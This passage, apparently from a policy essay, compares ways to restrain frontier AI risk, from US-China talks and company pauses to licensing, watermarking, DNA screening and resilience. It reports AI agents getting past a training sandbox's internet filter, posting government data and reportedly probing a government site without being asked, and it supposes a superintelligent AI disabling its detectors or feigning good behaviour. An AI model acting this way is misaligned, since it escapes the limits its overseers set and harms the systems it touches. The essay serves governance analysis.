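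The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent also said American companies must keep their technological lead, and days earlier the US government had tightened controls on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

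None of these agreements limits training, opens a data centre to inspectors or stops the release of a model. The incident channel could still be valuable, because the two sides can warn each other about a runaway system even if they trust each other on nothing else. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, signed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972 and accepted inspections under START in 1991. If the first AI limits also took nine years to follow a hotline, the compute needed for a given ability would fall almost 20,000-fold in that time, even at the slowest rate Barnett cites.

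Ansari expects AI rules to develop in layers, from national laws to agreements between two countries and then a worldwide treaty, and says nuclear rules grew in a similar order. But the worldwide Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, four years before the first limits on American and Soviet missiles. Rival governments may therefore not need to settle their own rivalry before supporting rules that keep dangerous AI from others.

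### Acting before there is an agreement

Barnett's main concern is that governments may want a halt only after it has become impossible. He lists 15 ways this could happen, in four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chip monitoring fails or loses trust | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new ones | |
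| Training limits | | Distributed training improves; limits on research fail | Algorithms improve; new methods or heavier inference make the limits obsolete |
| Dangerous models | | | Someone trains one, releases one, or releases one that can operate without people |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; states fail to deter cheating | Society comes to depend on AI; alliances shift or war breaks out | |

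Only four of the 15 are reversible, and three of those are political. A government can change its mind about inspections after one frightening incident, but it cannot undo the discovery of a better algorithm. Barnett is therefore less worried by the lack of an agreement today than by the technical changes that continue in the meantime. He also thinks nobody will recognise the point of no return in advance, because developers do not know before training a model what it will be able to do.

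He recommends five steps: keep track of AI chips, keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections, develop ways to monitor chips, make developers report their models' abilities, and talk to China. The United States and its allies could take the first four without China's consent. Governments would also encourage small buyers to rent chips instead of owning them, so that more chips stay in large data centres that inspectors could find.

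These steps would have greater drawbacks than Barnett's description of them as "relatively small" suggests. Renting chips would expose more customers to outages at a few cloud providers. Countries that want their own chips would have to accept foreign control. According to a model that Ansari cites, very strict export controls could also help disperse the supply chain.

The argument about an invisible point of no return supports acting early, but it also gives no guide to how much to restrict, so someone could use it to justify almost any precaution. It is most convincing for steps that would be worthwhile even without a treaty. For example, customs officers could use location checks to find smuggled chips whether or not Washington and Beijing ever agree to a halt. But if only one country restricted AI research, it would slow its own developers while researchers elsewhere kept publishing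 better methods.

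## Company pledges, licensing, output marking and resilience

When a company slows down alone, its rivals keep going, just as a country's do. Its own safety measures may still be worth having, but it can't promise much about the industry's overall risk. Leading developers have begun to write this distinction into their policies.

### What Anthropic will do alone

Until Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it was committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 8, separates the company's own plans, "those which we expect to achieve regardless of what any other company does", from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the recommendations.

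For dangerous abilities, there is a wide gap between what Anthropic pledges to do itself and what it recommends for the industry. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic would extend protections at least as strong as its present ones to more kinds of requests. It recommends that the industry adopt security at roughly RAND's SL4, which should stop routine operations by leading state hackers.

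Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem. If one developer stopped to add safeguards and the others did not, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that some of the industry recommendations used to be commitments Anthropic made on its own. The new policy is clearer about what depends on other companies, but it promises less.

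Many of Anthropic's plans are targets in a published roadmap, which the company calls "not hard commitments". According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic met at least one target almost three months early, when it finished an automated system in October for finding ways past its filters on chemical and biological weapons. The system was meant to match the hundreds of outsiders Anthropic pays to find such flaws. Anthropic didn't need rivals to cooperate, but it also judged its own success.

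Other promises depend on what competitors do. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| None will soon have such a model | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
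| All those with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| One has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires a delay when several companies are close together and one of them is careless. If Anthropic has four such competitors and each independently has an 80% chance of making a strong safety case, all four will do so only 41% of the time. In the other 59% of cases, Anthropic can go ahead without breaking its promises, although it says it would strongly consider pausing anyway.

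OpenAI's framework also allows adjustments if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to the newsletter The Rundown AI. Google makes a similar exception for the security of its model weights. A single careless release could therefore give all three companies a reason to relax their safeguards.

Pledges can also spread through competition for recruits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few had done so, he writes, those companies became much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own strategy, but a measure that takes little effort could plausibly spread this way without an agreement. This is less likely to work for a measure that sets a company back by months.

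### OpenAI's pause and what a longer one would need

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot on the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter on internet addresses. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with software tools.

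The pause ended on October 1. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI did not need anyone's consent to pause some of its AI training, and Anthropic did not need it to do the same around the start of September, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). On November 30, Anthropic went further and delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks. Nolan reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) that it was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work.

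Pausing is not always bad for business. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after that announcement, although weekend rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking may have contributed. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

The longer a company pauses, the more of its lead it loses. If it is six months ahead of its nearest rival, an 11-day pause uses up 6% of its lead and a six-week pause uses up 23%. A six-month pause uses up the whole lead and, if the rival is less careful, puts a less careful company in front. Leading American developers are probably less than six months apart, so a shorter pause would have the same effect.

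Amodei wants a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Acting alone, Anthropic will try a 14-day wait, less than a quarter as long.

A longer pause would have to include every developer able to catch up. Each would need to know that the others had stopped, which is hard to confirm from outside because training happens on private servers. Independent evaluators with the same access as employees could check, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Somebody would also need the power to penalise any company that kept training. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products might break American antitrust law unless the government authorised it.

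The industry has agreed on the general idea but not on these details. By August all the frontier companies had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, though Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. In September OpenAI said it would develop voluntary standards with other companies "with or without government support". On November 30 it proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and pass each limit only after showing they have enough safeguards.

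OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better, and a model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance scores 8. Companies could compare scores only if they used the same text and kept it out of their training data. A developer could also measure a model first and then train it to be much better at hacking. Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

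The US government could supply the missing authority at home, but President Trump said in September that it would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Even a willing president would face the same difficulty between countries, which is why Barnett thinks almost any lasting restraint needs international inspection.

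### Licensing by export control

Under a licensing system, a developer may not release a model until a regulator approves it. The United States does not officially have one. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before release, and it expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Lawfare analysis *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

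This worked very well as a chokepoint. One government gave an order to one company, which ran the models on servers it controlled and could switch them off for everyone. If the models had turned out to be safe, the mistake would also have been easy to correct. If Anthropic had published the weights on June 11, the same order would have achieved almost nothing.

The order did not bind developers elsewhere, and the Commerce Department had no similar power over Moonshot's Kimi K3 when it appeared in July. An American licence can delay the spread of a new ability only while no foreign company has it.

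The withdrawal may also have made foreign governments less willing to rely on American models. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* warns that a handful of companies can cut off other countries' access to AI, and that the companies' home governments may force them to do so. It recommends agreements that guarantee access, like the ones industrial countries made for oil after the 1973 crisis. Without such guarantees, a cautious foreign government has a reason to prefer open-weight models.

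American companies also have little idea what standard they must meet. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Secrecy may protect some of the tests, but it makes safety decisions hard to tell from political or commercial ones.

A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have made the government's power clearer and narrower. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Organisations that evaluate models would not have needed a licence. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise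 enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. A court hearing protects companies from arbitrary orders, and a hosted model can stay online during the hearing and still be withdrawn afterwards. An open-weight model can't be withdrawn once it is published, so a judge would have to rule before publication. Proving that a catastrophe is imminent would be especially hard at that stage, because nobody outside the company would have used the model.

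Six weeks later Amodei asked for much more, including independent audits, the 60-to-90-day wait and compulsory risk assessments for models that companies use only internally. Congress could impose all of this on American developers without a treaty. The wait would be the hardest part to maintain, because it causes the longest delay and foreign competitors would not have to observe it.

### Marking what AI produces

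Some proposals try to make models' output recognisable without changing the models. A watermark is a pattern hidden in the output itself. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for text. Before a model chooses each word, a program uses the previous word to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half, and makes green words slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone who knows the rule can detect it by counting the green words.

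In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 would be green, with a standard deviation of about 7. If 140 are green, the text is almost certainly watermarked, because the odds of getting that many by chance are less than one in 100 million. The count is less conclusive for short passages, and paraphrasing the text weakens the pattern.

A provenance record is a signed file history. It can show that a particular camera took an image or that an AI tool made it, and the signature reveals whether someone has altered the record. Adobe, Microsoft, Google and other companies support a common standard called C2PA. But the record is attached to the file, so a screenshot of the image doesn't include it.

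The EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect it. This requirement took effect on August 2, 2026, with a few extra months for systems already on the market. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. Neither the EU nor China needed the other's agreement, and companies that sell in both markets must follow both laws.

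One capable model that does not mark its output is enough to weaken the whole marking scheme. The EU's marking duty also covers open-source systems, but the code that adds a watermark usually runs alongside the model, and anyone who downloads both can delete that code.

Suppose that half of 1,000 images are photographs and half come from AI, and that 90% of the AI images carry a mark. The marks identify 450 images as AI-made. Of the 550 without a mark, 50 still come from AI, or about one in eleven. Those 50 are likely to include most of the images made to deceive, because forgers have the most reason to choose a model that doesn't mark its output. If people learn to expect marks on AI images, they may trust unmarked forgeries more.

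Marking genuine material avoids much of this difficulty. A newspaper can sign its own photographs, and readers can verify them whether or not any AI developer cooperates. A missing signature would prove little, since most genuine photographs don't have one, but each organisation that signs its work gives readers more material they can verify.

### Screening orders for DNA

Commercial DNA suppliers are another possible chokepoint, outside the AI industry. Someone who used AI to design a dangerous virus would still have to make it, and laboratories commonly order DNA from these suppliers. The suppliers can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is.

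Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, have already agreed to screen both orders and customers. They are commonly said to account for about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. That would be good coverage for a rationing scheme, but a malicious customer needs only one supplier to accept one small order. If ten suppliers outside the group each independently had a 50% chance of refusing that customer, the chance that all ten would refuse would be only about 0.1%.

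The law has left much of this voluntary. Under a 2024 US framework, researchers with federal funding were to buy only from suppliers that screen, but buyers without federal money were never covered. Foreign suppliers that wanted the federally funded customers would have to screen too, whatever their own governments required. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.

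A bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced early in 2026 would make screening of DNA orders compulsory in the United States. The European Commission proposed similar duties in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. Laws in the main producing countries would cover most of the market, but a supplier elsewhere could still accept an order that others had refused. Some laboratories also have machines that make short pieces of DNA on site, so manufacturers would have to build the same checks into those machines.

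Screening also has a shared dependency, because many suppliers use the same few software tools. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues found that these tools missed many dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned, which left many suppliers exposed at once. The developers of several tools then improved them, and on average the updated versions caught 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to work. Such updates could protect all the suppliers that use these tools without a new law.

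### Resilience

Resilience measures are meant to limit the damage from the attacks and accidents that will still happen. A company that halves the time it takes to install security fixes halves its own exposure even if no one else changes anything. Project Glasswing and safer default settings in open-source libraries help in the same way, on a larger scale.

Protection can also spread to people who do nothing. Suppose a computer worm passes from each infected machine to R others, on average, before somebody cleans that machine. The worm dies out once the share of protected machines exceeds

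1 − 1/R

If R is 2, protecting a little over half of the machines is enough, and if R is 4, the share rises to 75%. The same formula applies to vaccination against a disease. Real networks are less uniform, but everyone still benefits well before everyone takes part.

If infections double every four days, an outbreak detected three weeks sooner is about 38 times smaller when it is found. The United States tests volunteers and aircraft wastewater at some of its airports, which can reveal a new variant from abroad even if the country where it began has not reported it. Each additional airport or city that runs such tests makes early detection more likely.

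Incident reports help people avoid repeating one another's mistakes. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. Condon reports that in one case they collected freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked to. Transluce, an independent evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried to hack a Department of Education site. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

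Other developers could have used a warning in the summer to check their own agents. A government can require companies under its authority to report such incidents, as California does for critical ones, and a report is useful even if companies in other countries don't report theirs. Companies still have a reason to hide embarrassing incidents, so outside evaluators remain important.

Critics object that resilience works best against harms that society can survive and learn from. A hospital can restore its computers after an attack, but a sufficiently contagious engineered virus might spread worldwide before anyone could produce a vaccine. A superintelligent AI that wanted to take control could disable the systems meant to detect it, or behave well until it was too late to respond. Governments that spend on resilience might also assume they had dealt with the problem.

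*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that as AI gets cheaper to develop, more people gain access to a given ability, and restricting it becomes less practical. Society will then need other defences, even if restrictions worked well at first. Resilience can also make up for some of the restrictions' failures. For example, if restrictions cut the chance of a serious attack from 10% to 5%, and better preparation prevents disaster in half of the remaining cases, the chance of a disaster falls to 2.5%.

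The reply is strong for cyberattacks and disease, where the same preparations help against both small and large disasters. It does little to address the worry about an AI takeover, because recovery may be impossible afterward. To prevent a takeover, every developer of a sufficiently powerful model has to contain and test it before anything goes wrong.

### Thirteen levers compared

The verdicts below assume the laws and agreements in place in early December 2026.

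| Lever | Who must comply | Can anyone bind them? | Is a failure reversible? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on exporting EUV machines | ASML | Yes, the Dutch government | Partly, since a stray machine needs ASML's parts and engineers | Works now |
| Ban on new immersion DUV machines | ASML and Nikon | Yes, if the Dutch and Japanese governments act together, possibly under US pressure | Not for machines already in China | Needs an agreement that is in dispute |
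| Controls on AI chips | Manufacturers, resellers and buyers | Partly, because smugglers evade the law | Rarely, once chips are smuggled | Slows developers but does not stop them |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Nearly every provider large enough for the job | The United States can bind American providers, but not Chinese ones | Yes, until the customer downloads the weights | Could work for very large training runs |
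| Withholding dangerous open weights | Every developer able to build a comparable model | Only each developer's own government | No | Needs an agreement that does not exist |
| Filtering training data | Each developer, for its own model | Each government at home | Not after an open release | Works alone, but protects only one model |
| Repairs and safer defaults in open-source software | A few maintainers, then users who update | Mostly unnecessary | Usually, though stolen data stays stolen | Works without agreement |
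| Company pause | One company if short, all close rivals if long | Governments could, but none has required it | Yes, if no rival releases something dangerous meanwhile | A short pause works alone and a long one does not |
| Licence before release | Developers under the licensing government | Yes, at home | Yes for hosted models, no for open weights | Works within one country |
| Marking AI output | Every capable generator | Partly, through rules for companies that sell in a market | No, because unmarked models remain available | Identifies honest output, but not most deception |
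| DNA synthesis screening | Nearly every supplier and maker of synthesis machines | Each government at home, and large buyers through their contracts | Not after a dangerous order arrives | Useful now, but needs wider laws |
| Patching, outbreak detection and incident reporting | Anyone willing, with more benefit as more join | Often unnecessary | Usually | Works without agreement against survivable harms |
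| Halt to frontier training | The United States, China and every other country with enough chips | No | Only before someone finishes a dangerous model | Needs an agreement that does not exist |
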